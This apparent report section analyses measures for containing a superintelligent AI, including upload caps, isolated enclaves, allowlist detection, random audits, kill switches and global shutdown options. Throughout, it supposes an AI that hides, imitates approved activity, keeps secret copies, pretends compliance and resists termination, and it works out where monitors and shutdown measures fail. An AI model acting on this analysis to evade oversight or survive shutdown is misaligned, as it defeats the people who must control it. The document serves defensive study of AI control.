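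The operators can use compression too, to shrink the AI's answers before they leave. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a proposal from February 2024, would place a weaker model, whose theft would be acceptable, on both sides of the barrier. Where the weaker model can predict the strong one's next word, almost no data needs to cross. In the most optimistic case, the answers shrink to a tenth of a bit per token, so a link of 1 kilobit per second carries 10,000 tokens per second. Drafts, intermediate reasoning and users' questions can stay inside. The AI's answers over its lifetime might then take up less data than its weights, so a cap on outgoing data could permit normal service and still prevent theft of the complete weights.

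That is plausible for a laboratory's best model if few people use it, but much less so for a popular one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company's systems were producing about 100 billion words a day. Uncompressed, that is roughly half a terabyte, so four days of output would match the trillion-parameter model in size. Dividing the traffic among many data centres, each with its own cap, would help. A thief also couldn't use the whole connection without spoiling the answers customers see. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to limit how much stolen data an attacker can hide in those answers, by estimating how likely it is that the approved model produced each token without tampering. Anthropic already caps outgoing data, according to the same paper.

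The Redwood proposal estimates about a 25% chance that caps could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. These are the guesses of one person who admits to not being a security expert. Even a perfect cap would not stop intruders from using the model where it is.

### Security Level 5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) combines most of these barriers in a single plan. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consulted security staff from the leading AI companies. Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, means protection that could plausibly defeat the world's most capable state hackers. The draft likens them to a team of 1,000 people with years to work, up to $1 billion to spend and knowledge years ahead of the public's.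 It covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, because the group wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

The plan has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network, although encrypted links may connect its own buildings in different cities. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The inner layer is made up of "Weight Enclaves", which hold the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave is inside a single building and runs only tested and signed code, and programmers can't experiment with code there. An AI that designs and runs research experiments does so on restricted machines in the outer layer. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and anything over the limit has to travel on an encrypted drive.

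All of this equipment is kept in "Red Zones", which resemble the rooms where governments handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier with radio shielding, and windows are allowed only where safety rules require them. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, a camera or a microphone. People enter through double doors that don't open at the same time, and at least two people with the highest clearance must be present. If sensitive material is in the open, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. Data from outside, such as new training texts, is held in a separate area until software has checked it for hidden attacks and people have reviewed anything suspicious.

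Isolation would be a heavy burden, and it may make some of the work impractical. AI companies like to train a large model across several sites at once, which requires constant heavy data traffic between them. Under the draft, companies might have to exchange the data once a day on physical drives, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may prove infeasible. They haven't yet decided how tight the cap should be, and they doubt that anyone can currently detect a sophisticated attack hidden in training data. They also don't know whether long-distance links can be secured against a hostile state.

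For a superintelligence, the biggest gap is that the draft contains no measures designed specifically for a model that is itself the adversary. The draft acknowledges this but says that defences against spies should cover much of the same ground. That seems right for theft, since the cap on outgoing data slows down an escaping model as much as a stolen one, but not for influence. To save capacity, the draft suggests that the strongest model could send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. That is sensible against spies, but all the data leaving the enclave would then be instructions to other machines.

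### The same barriers around human systems

Barriers around one AI do not protect infrastructure from another AI that someone runs without them. Hardening the infrastructure itself is meant to cover that case, and engineers in industrial plants have done this for decades.

Industrial plants usually divide their networks into zones. Sensors, pumps and valves are at the bottom, followed by the controllers that operate them, then the control room, and finally the office network, with its e-mail and web browsers, at the top. Between the control room and the offices there is often a buffer, called a demilitarised zone, where the two sides can exchange files without connecting directly. An intruder who tricks an accountant into opening an attachment must still get through several barriers to reach a valve. The catalogue of US government security controls that Thiergart and colleagues adapt for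 AI laboratories includes both buffer networks and hardware that lets data pass in only one direction.

AI makes this arrangement harder to maintain because it is most useful when connected to everything. Suppose a water company wants an AI to schedule its pumps. In the safest version, sensor readings leave the plant through a data diode, the AI recommends a schedule, and an operator types it in. An attacker who took over the AI could still give bad advice, but couldn't operate a pump. Typing in a new schedule once a day is only a nuisance, but if the schedule changes every minute, the company will be tempted to connect the AI directly to the controllers, which would create an approved path through every zone.

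Official guidance favours the first version. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Britain and other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advise operators to ask whether they need AI at all. If operators do, the agencies prefer sending data out of the plant to giving the AI lasting access to it. They also advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to have a way to keep running when the AI fails. The agencies had ordinary faults and hackers in mind, but the advice also suits a more dangerous AI.

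### Could hardening hold against a superintelligence?

*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, by RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, suggests that engineers might be able to base safeguards on the limits of computation, information theory and physics, which an ASI would still have to obey. Engineers already build secure systems in much the same way, on problems that are hard to compute. The paper presents this idea as a hypothesis for others to test.

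In one story, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. AIvan starts by finding stored keys and becomes more capable in each scene, until it is inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, putting their equipment in Faraday cages and switching to post-quantum encryption. Finally, they turn to the one-time pad, a secret string of truly random bits as long as the message.

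To use the pad, Alice flips each bit of her message where the pad has a 1 and leaves it alone where the pad has a 0. Bob, who has the same pad, reverses the process. If AIvan intercepts a 1, the original bit was 1 if the pad had a 0 there, and 0 if the pad had a 1, and both are equally likely. The same is true of every other bit, so no future computer or mathematical discovery will let AIvan learn anything from the intercepted text except the message's length.

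Few people use one-time pads, because the pad has to be delivered secretly in advance and no part of it can ever be reused. The pad protects the message only in transit. If AIvan controls Alice's computer, it can read what she types. It could also flip bits in transit without being able to read them, so Alice and Bob need a separate check that the message is intact.

The other limits are less solid foundations. Many results about hard computations concern methods that must solve every case of a problem. As *10 quick takes about AGI* explains, such a result doesn't rule out a shortcut for one particular case, and an attacker needs to solve only that one. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced show that people can trust a piece of mathematics for years before anyone finds the flaw.

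Physics limits what an ASI could predict. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes how, in chaotic systems, uncertainty at the scale of atoms can quickly grow until no level of intelligence could predict the motion of large objects. An ASI therefore couldn't calculate every consequence of a complicated plan in advance. It might have to try things out, and defenders could notice the attempts. But many attacks, such as exploiting an unpatched controller, don't require long-range prediction.

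*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people have already defeated many of the safeguards RAND recommends. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and a cap on data transfer is little help if the attack needs only a few bytes. The commentary also predicts that an ASI would get around Faraday cages and encryption by manipulating the people who use them.

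Stuxnet supports RAND's argument better than the critic allows. The air gap forced the attackers, whom most experts identify as the United States and Israel, to run a long and expensive operation. It may also have contributed to the program's detection, since researchers found it after it eventually spread to other computers. By then, however, the attackers had probably wrecked about a thousand centrifuges.

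The critic's second worry is that defenders might not be able to upgrade their security fast enough. RAND accepts that they would have to keep re-evaluating it, and a full round of upgrades can take years, but AI might go from manageable to superhuman in a few months. Participants in RAND's own crisis exercises came to a similar view. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), officials considered a fictional robot insurgency and listed more resilient infrastructure among the things a government must have before such a crisis starts.

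There is also a lot to protect. The critic lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water, power plants, and self-driving cars that a hacker could turn into weapons. The SL5 Task Force is allowing years to secure a few data centres, while the United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, many with only a handful of staff.

How much those numbers matter depends on what the attacker needs. If each of 1,000 sites independently has a 99% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them hold is about 0.004%. An ASI that needs only one success, such as breaching a laboratory that stores a deadly virus, will almost certainly get it. If its plan requires ten particular sites to fail together, and each has a 10% chance of failing, its odds are one in ten billion. Hardening is therefore much better at preventing a coordinated collapse than at preventing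 every individual disaster. Both calculations assume that sites fail independently, but many plants use the same controllers, and one flaw could expose all of them to attack at once. This is a good reason to copy the SL5 draft's rule about using two suppliers.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want safeguards that force an ASI to spend more time, computing power or energy and make it more likely that somebody notices, which would give people a chance to respond. They don't promise that every site will withstand an attack. Their aim is reasonable for a dam whose operators can switch to manual control, but it helps less against an attack that is over in minutes.

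The critic grants that hardening has one large advantage, which is that it works no matter who built the AI or what they want from it. It would protect people from a stolen model or a dictator's obedient one as well as from an ASI with its own goals. The critic would start by giving fewer people access to weapons of mass destruction and the controls of vital infrastructure, and by requiring more people to agree before anyone can use them.

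## Does separation make a hidden AI easier to detect?

Slowing an ASI down gives people time to respond only if somebody notices it. On today's networks, the few events it caused would go unnoticed among billions of ordinary ones. If separation came with lists of approved activity, investigators could look only at activity that wasn't listed.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose a large network records a billion events a day, such as programs starting, files changing and messages leaving, and a hidden AI causes 100 of them. A very good detector catches 99.9% of the AI's events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the others. It produces about 100 true alarms a day and about a million false ones. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, the network needs about 21,000 full-time investigators, and only about one alarm in 10,000 is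 real.

Now suppose an allowlist covers all but 10,000 of the day's events, and the AI's 100 events are among those 10,000. The same detector, applied only to events outside the allowlist, gives about 100 true alarms and 10 false ones, few enough for three people to check in a day.

With or without sorting, an alarm multiplies the odds that an event is the AI's by the same factor, 99.9% divided by 0.1%, or 999. Without sorting, the odds start at about 1 to 10 million and rise to only 1 to 10,000. With sorting, they start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 10 to 1. To reach 10 to 1 without sorting, engineers would need a detector that raised a false alarm on only one ordinary event in 100 million.

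The table adds two less favourable cases, using the same detector.

| Case | Events checked | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 1 billion | 100 | 1 million | 0.01% |
| Strict allowlist | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Looser allowlist | 10 million | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Strict allowlist, but 90 of the AI's 100 events imitate approved activity | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

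The looser list still covers 99% of all events, which would be hard to achieve on a network full of web pages and programmers' test versions, but 99% of its alarms are false. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would avoid the problem by treating every unknown program as malware "without additional analysis or evidence". With the strict list, that would stop all 100 of the AI's events every day, but it would also stop 9,900 legitimate ones, and someone would have to handle the resulting complaints.

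Imperfect imitation hurts detection less than the last row of the table suggests. Ten true alarms a day are plenty, because one confirmed event could start a proper investigation. Even an AI that made a mistake in only one event in a thousand would reveal itself about every ten days. But if all 100 events pass for approved activity, the investigators see nothing. They could run the detector on approved events too, but that would bring back the million false alarms.

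### The AI that breaks the rules

An ASI that keeps its programs in the right compartment and its files in the right formats is already doing what people ask. An ASI that is trying to hide, which is the kind people most need to find, has every reason to make its programs and files look human, much as a getaway driver fits stolen number plates because a car without plates would attract attention.

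Researchers have tested this on AI agents that browse the web for people, though nobody can test it on an ASI. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) had seven such agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a specially built website. The site recorded technical details of each visitor's browser and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. A classifier trained on these data detected all seven agents. Bot detection from Cloudflare, whose services more than a fifth of websites use, detected one. Behaviour revealed the agents much more reliably than browser details did, since several agents used the same browser.

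Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to websites with various anti-bot defences. Some agents got past every defence, but Fayolle and colleagues could still tell all six from people, and from one another, by combining traces from the network connection, the web request and the browser. Tools for disguising an agent often made it easier to spot. In a separate study, one popular agent gave itself away in 89% of its requests by sending a combination of technical labels that no real browser would produce (*Whose Agent Are You?*, 2026).

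So imitating a person is harder than it sounds, and a poor imitation can be easier to detect than no imitation at all. This favours separation, but the evidence comes from tools built mainly to finish tasks. An ASI could practise against copies of the detectors until they no longer caught it. Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes it as still unclear whether agents show patterns distinct from those of people and of ordinary bots, and notes that a simple script can also pose as an agent.

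The experiments are also far too small to establish the false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues recorded 546 human sessions and kept a fifth of their data for testing, or about 109 human sessions. Even if the classifier had judged all of those correctly, its actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. At a billion events a day, that would mean 27 million false alarms daily.

### Enforcement, rewards, sampling and pardons

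Wittkotter and Yampolskiy rely mainly on hardware enforcement, which doesn't depend on an ASI's goodwill. On a device with watchdogs, an unlisted program can't run. This is effective against hidden code, but much less effective against an ASI that works through approved software, for example by sending e-mails from a stolen account in an ordinary browser. In that case the program is on the list, the files are in human formats, and the traffic is ordinary e-mail. On devices without watchdogs, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think reliable detection is "most likely impossible".

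They also want to reward compliance. ASIs would earn a special currency by solving problems for people and could spend it on computing power. Those that reported another ASI's violations would earn more, and those that knew of a violation and kept quiet would count as conspirators. An ASI in hiding could come forward in return for a backup in one of the shelters. This might well win over an ASI whose goals need only a modest amount of computing power. An ASI that wants more than people would ever sell has little to gain by coming forward, and it could also send one copy to the shelter and leave another in hiding. The offer is attractive only when hiding is risky, so it depends on detection that already works.

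Today's web gives bots a reason not to identify themselves. Fayolle and colleagues note that crawlers from companies such as OpenAI often do so, which makes them easy for a website to block. A site can also publish a file asking bots to stay away from certain pages, but compliance is voluntary and web agents often ignore it. A reward scheme would first have to ensure that honest bots are not worse off.

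#### Random checks

The third measure is random, secret sampling. Most of the detection tools would stay inactive until an ASI emerged. People would then activate some of them without revealing which, and examine only a sample of the ASIs' actions, so an ASI could never be sure that a particular act had gone unnoticed.

As with a slow theft of model weights, the risk of detection adds up. If inspectors examine 1% of events and recognise every violation they examine, an ASI that breaks the rules once has a 1% chance of being caught. The chance rises to 63% for 100 violations and 95% for 300. Sampling is therefore a good defence against repeated cheating, such as stealing a little storage every day, but not against a single decisive act. It also works less well if the ASI makes its violations look like normal activity. If inspectors recognise only a tenth of the violations they examine, the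 chance of catching an ASI that breaks the rules 100 times falls from 63% to about 10%.

Secrecy can delay the response to a violation. If people act as soon as they find one, they reveal to the ASI which behaviour they are watching. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suggest waiting, which lets people gather more evidence but leaves a dangerous ASI active in the meantime.

Some violations are also much easier to recognise than others. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy list nine kinds that tools should detect automatically. Separation makes some of these easy to check, such as a file in the wrong format or a program missing from the repository. The list also includes ASIs acting together as one, and deceiving people by withholding information. An inspector could read every byte of a conversation without knowing what the ASI had withheld, and separating its files from human ones would hardly help.

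#### Confessions

Pardons are meant to help inspectors learn more from the few violations they find. Once sampling has turned up several cases of the same violation, people confront all the ASIs and offer to pardon whatever they confess. An ASI that leaves out an incident people have evidence of faces termination or severe punishment. Since it doesn't know what evidence exists, its safest course is to confess everything. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy conclude that breaking the rules would become pointless for a rational ASI.

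That is too optimistic, because an ASI should conceal an incident if the benefit of secrecy exceeds the probability that people have evidence multiplied by what the ASI would lose by being terminated. Hiding a minor theft of computing time brings little benefit, so confessing is sensible. The policy works least well for a hidden copy on an unregistered server, which is the violation people most need to hear about. Keeping the copy secret brings a large benefit, and the ASI would lose less by being terminated because the copy would survive.

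It could also punish the innocent. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy accept that every detector is "likely flawed", and even in the favourable case with the strict allowlist, one alarm in eleven is false. A falsely accused ASI would face termination unless it invented a confession. The outside recorders that collect the watchdogs' reports are partly meant to catch such mistakes by comparing each report with other evidence, which is feasible for 110 alarms a day but not for a million.

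### Can people still draw the line?

All of this assumes that each event comes from either a person or an AI. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reported Cloudflare's estimate that automated systems made 57.5% of requests for web content in June 2026. In March, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had expected automated requests to outnumber human ones only in 2027, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

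The figure covers every kind of automated system, including search-engine crawlers and programs that check whether a site is online. AI bots account for a smaller share, making 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025, according to a Cloudflare figure cited by Wang and colleagues. Much of the older automated traffic is fairly easy to trace because it comes from data centres. Virginia, which has many data centres, accounts for 27% of American bot traffic.

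Activity is harder to classify as human or AI when an agent acts for a particular person. Some of these agents run in the user's own browser, on the user's home connection, and are logged in to the user's accounts. If Alice tells an agent to find a cheap flight and it books one with her card, the booking is legally hers even though the agent made it, so it doesn't fit well in either category. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says that a significant part of what agents do is on behalf of human users. Software is also hard to classify, since programmers now routinely mix their own code with an AI's.

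An AI majority also lets a rogue ASI hide among other AIs. Instead of impersonating a human, it could pose as one of the millions of agents that people have authorised. Investigators would then have to work out which AI was behind an event, as well as whether an AI was behind it at all.

### Marking AI activity

Companies, standards bodies and governments have begun to mark AI activity, mostly to manage web traffic, hold companies responsible and stop people from mistaking synthetic media for real recordings. None of them did so with a hidden superintelligence in mind.

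The strongest legal duties come from the European Union's AI Act. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), explains the duties that began on 2 August 2026. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text on a matter of public interest, must label it clearly, and users must know when they are dealing with an AI.

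A separate duty requires AI developers to put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. For systems already on the market in August, it took effect on 2 December. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also lists an exemption for tools that only help with editing and don't substantially change the user's input. The EU hasn't finished the common technical standards for the marks, so companies don't always know which method to use. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers guidance in the meantime, but signing up is voluntary.

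These marks help readers check whether a photograph is real, but they are of little use for finding a hidden AI. A fine of 3% of turnover can deter a company but not an escaped program. Unmarked text could come from a person, an exempt tool or an AI that ignores the law. The marking duty also applies only to content, so it doesn't cover an AI that changes a password or starts a pump.

#### Identifiers for agents

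Identifiers are closer to what Wittkotter and Yampolskiy need. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes an extension to OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons. An agent logging in to a service would have to give its type, the organisation that provides it and a number unique to that running copy.

The last item is essential because a description of the model isn't enough to identify an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that two agents from the same release have the same hash code for their model weights. The hash code narrows the search to a group, as a car's make and colour would, but doesn't show which copy broke the rules.

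Microsoft and the identity company Okta already sell systems that give agents their own identities. These work best inside one organisation, which can see the machines its agents run on. A bank that receives a request from somebody else's agent can't see the machine that agent runs on. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, found no technical standard that covers the whole chain when a person instructs an agent and that agent passes the work to others. It also found no US federal law on AI identity, and no country with rules that settle who is liable when such an agent exceeds its instructions.

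#### Signed web traffic

Web Bot Auth, the most advanced scheme for identifying bots on the open web, applies the idea of code signing to web requests. An agent signs each request, and its operator publishes the public key at a web address where any website can fetch it. This is much better than the usual practice, in which a bot sends a name that any other bot can copy.

The *Web Bot Auth directory* from Lumar, which sells website-analysis tools, reports that OpenAI signs its agents' traffic and that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the sites they serve, but it describes the scheme as niche on the open web. The official standard is behind schedule. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had planned to submit finished specifications for approval in April 2026. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated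 traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current text, is a first working-group draft dated 1 September.

Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, acknowledge that a valid signature shows only that somebody with the right key signed the request, not who operates the agent or whether it is harmless. An operator with a bad reputation can also drop one address and set up another. The protocol "targets honest clients", and a website that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group explicitly excludes the problem of distinguishing people from bots that don't take part.

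Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, by contrast, need a missing mark to be suspicious. Having every honest bot sign its requests would help only slightly. Cloudflare's percentages would divide the billion events in the earlier example into 575 million automated events and 425 million human ones. If all the bots signed, investigators could set aside the 575 million, but the detector would still raise about 425,000 false alarms on the rest. Getting down to 10,000 unexplained events would also require a way to vouch for nearly everything people do.

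### Marking human activity

For two decades, websites have tried to distinguish people from bots with CAPTCHAs, puzzles in which a visitor picks out traffic lights or reads distorted letters. AI can now solve many of them. When it can't, bot operators pay workers at what Fayolle and colleagues call CAPTCHA farms to solve them by hand.

A personhood credential would replace the puzzle with a cryptographic proof. An issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then puts one on the applicant's phone. The phone can prove to a website that its owner holds a valid credential without revealing the owner's name. In well-designed versions, two websites also can't link their visits to the same person.

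Early forms of proof of personhood exist. World, a project Sam Altman co-founded, has issued credentials since 2023 to people who let it scan their irises. EU law gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer residents a digital identity wallet, which holds official documents and could also support proof of personhood. But few services require such proof for everyday activity, and a general requirement would exclude anyone who couldn't get a credential or didn't want one.

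The main benefit of credentials would be to limit how many people an AI could pose as. Without them, an AI can open a million accounts and pose as a million people, whereas a credential requirement would force it to get a real person's credential for each one. It could steal or rent them, and CAPTCHA farms show that people will sell this kind of help cheaply, but a thousand rented credentials would let it pose as only a thousand people. Renting would be hard to trace because the privacy protection prevents websites from linking visits, so they couldn't detect that the same credential was in use on hundreds of sites at once. Designers could cap how often each credential works, though this would somewhat inconvenience heavy users.

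A credential also can't show who is using it. A clerk who lets an agent file insurance claims under her login has done nothing dishonest, but a machine is now acting under a human's credential. The service could ask for a new face scan before each important step, such as a large payment. People might put up with that a few times a day, but not for every file they save or message they send.

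## Does separation make shutdown easier?

Once investigators have confirmed an alarm, somebody has to switch the AI off, which can mean at least four different things.

An operator can stop the running program from a keyboard in seconds, but the model's weights stay on the disk, and the software that manages large data centres often restarts stopped programs automatically.

Cutting the power works even if the AI has taken over the software. It also switches off everything else on the same supply, and someone has to disconnect the batteries and backup generators too. When the power comes back, the AI can start again from its files.

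Revoking access means cancelling the passwords, keys and network permissions the AI uses. The AI keeps running, so investigators can study it, but it can't operate other systems unless it has credentials nobody knows about.

Erasure deletes the weights, and anything else the AI needs to restart, from every disk, backup and memory stick. It is the only permanent method of the four, and the only one that requires people to know where every copy is.

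An ASI needs power, processors, communication and memory, but Wittkotter and Yampolskiy argue that only its memory makes it that particular ASI, so their kill switch targets the memory. They would leave the power and network on for a while as bait, because an ASI that uses them may reveal where it keeps its files.

Operators can already stop a program or cut the power in their own building. Separation could give them a list of the places to erase. It might also let them erase an ASI by destroying its encryption key, as data centres already do with old disks. If a file exists only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, wherever it is stored. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would accept making an ASI's data inaccessible instead of deleting it, and their design gives each ASI its own encrypted storage. But an ASI has to decrypt itself to run, and if it has ever saved an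 unencrypted copy somewhere else, destroying the key won't make that copy unreadable.

### The global kill switch

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want every device to contain a receiver for a kill signal, perhaps inside one of the watchdogs. The signal would go out by radio or over the internet and could target every ASI or only one. A device that received it would immediately enter a "safe mode" that locks ASIs out. Deleting the ASIs' data could be a later step, which people could skip if the alarm turned out to be false.

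Safe mode is meant to prevent reinfection. If technicians cleaned one computer while its neighbours still held copies, the ASI could be back within minutes. As in an epidemic, the ASI tends to spread again if each surviving copy makes, on average, more than one lasting new copy before somebody removes it, and it dies out if the average is below one. Locking devices lowers that average. Each locked device would also listen for network traffic from surviving copies nearby.

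The signal also locks out AI-written software, so people who rely on that software would notice a difference, despite the promise that users wouldn't. For example, the prescription checker in the hospital pharmacy would stop. If such programs kept running, as the principle of preserving progress requires, an ASI could have hidden part of itself in one of them. The plan doesn't explain how the switch would determine which programs to lock out.

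The dead-man switch would put a device into the same safe mode without receiving an order. This would be especially useful in a shielded laboratory, because the metal walls that block an AI's outgoing radio signals would also block a broadcast kill order.

Designers would have to decide how many missed signals to tolerate. Suppose a billion devices expect an all-clear every hour, and each device misses 1% of them at random. If one missed signal were enough to lock a device, 10 million devices would lock every hour. If it took three in a row, about 1,000 would. Requiring ten in a row would mean almost no devices would lock by chance, but it would give an ASI that had silenced the transmitter ten hours to act. Real outages can also affect many devices at once. A storm that cut off a city for a day would lock every device there under any of these settings.

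Wittkotter and Yampolskiy hope that the backups in the shelters will make ASIs less determined to resist the switch. A "complete" shutdown deliberately leaves these copies intact. People know where the shelters are and can erase a backup later. However, an ASI that had only pretended to keep the rules would also have a backup there, and that backup would survive until somebody discovered the pretence.

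### Why the number of copies matters

Suppose people have a 0.999 probability of removing each copy of an AI, independently of the others. The probability of removing all *n* copies is then 0.999^*n*. The last column of the table shows the probability per copy needed for a 99% chance of removing them all.

| Copies | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Failure rate per copy needed for 99% |
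|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0045% | 1 in 1 million |

If a second, equally thorough sweep were independent of the first, each copy would have a one-in-a-million chance of surviving both, and the chance of removing all 10,000 would rise to 99%. But if the first sweep missed a copy because nobody knew about the computer it was on, the second will miss it for the same reason.

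A single hidden copy is more dangerous than thousands of registered ones. Suppose people have a 99% chance of erasing all 10,000 registered copies and a 50% chance of finding one unregistered copy. The unregistered copy lowers their chance of erasing every copy from 99% to just under 50%.

A kill signal's failures would be correlated across devices. If a flaw made the signal fail on every device at once 0.1% of the time, the chance of removing every copy would be 99.9%, however many copies there were, and all of them would survive the other 0.1% of the time.

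Separation makes shutdown more likely to work while it lasts, because it keeps the AI's copies few and their locations known. Limits on outgoing data also give people more time to respond by slowing an AI's escape. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a plan for responding to AIs that have escaped human control, describes a "self-exfiltration window" in which an AI has become independent but hasn't yet built up spare copies. During that time, people can still act against a few identifiable machines.

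Once a copy of the AI is outside the separated system, separation does much less to make shutdown easier. Watchdogs would keep the AI off the devices that have them, which might slow its spread. But the list of registered copies would no longer be complete, and nobody would know how many were missing.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at Britain's Foreign Office once asked Sourbut, a writer on AI risk, whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut sets aside the question of whether an AI would want to resist and lists six properties that make any system hard to switch off:

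- rapidity: it gains power faster than people can react;
- imperceptibility: people don't notice its power, or the harm it is heading for, until too late;
- robustness: it has no single point of failure;
- dependence: switching it off would hurt people who benefit from it;
- defence: it can fight back, or deter people from trying;
- expansionism: it copies itself or grows, which often brings the other properties with it.

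A system doesn't need all six, since enough of any one of them can make it very hard to unplug.

Separation mainly reduces imperceptibility and expansionism, because registered programs and labelled traffic make an AI easier to notice, and barriers around it make copying harder. It does less to reduce robustness, because developers have good commercial reasons to make their AI robust. Engineers already design important services to keep running when somebody pulls out a power cable, and Sourbut finds it unclear how to counter this. A company could keep its AI in a single building to make it easier to switch off, but then one fire or power cut would leave all its customers without service.

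Separation does almost nothing about the speed at which an ASI could act. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy acknowledge an old objection from the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the writer Vernor Vinge that an ASI would act so fast that people would always respond too late. They answer that people can limit the damage in advance by making products and infrastructure safer, which is an argument for hardening. Sourbut thinks faster shutdown mechanisms for data centres would help only a little at best.

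Separation also doesn't stop people from wanting to keep an AI running. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that today's AIs run in company data centres and that companies are hard to persuade to shut down a source of revenue. Sourbut expects resistance from the public too, perhaps as much from people attached to an AI companion as from those who depend on AI economically.

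### If a copy has already escaped

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures that might still work globally if a dangerous AI had spread around the world. The United States could conceivably take these measures alone and at short notice.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

The most drastic measure is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At full strength, even a one-centimetre wire picks up about 500 volts, enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse's field to a tenth, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Long cables pick up far more of the pulse, so the attack might spare much of the AI's hardware while destroying the power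 grid that people need.

One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Unless the United States had convinced other nuclear powers of its intentions, they would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

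#### Internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- Routing: the largest network operators could stop announcing which addresses they can reach, and most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all of these operators at once, and most of them are probably abroad.
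- Names: the domain name system translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be the easiest target. Stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day. An AI could also use the numbers directly, since names are, in Vermeer's phrase, "a solution to a human problem".
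- Physical connections: disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work.

Vermeer considers the first two technically challenging but perhaps feasible for a time, and a complete physical shutdown infeasible. None of the three would erase any copies of the AI. People would still have to find it and organise the search without the internet, while hospitals, banks and emergency services struggled with the same outage.

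#### AI against AI

People could also release other AI systems against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and remove the rogue AI. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other measures, though nobody has built them for this purpose.

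A hunter might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had to find computing power on stolen machines. But the hunter would need enough independence to fight a capable opponent, and more independence would make it harder to control. The vermin would ideally contain a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

Vermeer doubts that any of these measures would work reliably, even in combination, and concludes that preventing such a crisis is essential. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because they don't have global reach, but Vermeer thinks they would probably be better wherever people can identify specific targets. This is good evidence that keeping an AI's location known is valuable, and it also shows how few options remain once people lose track of it.

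### Rehearsals and response plans

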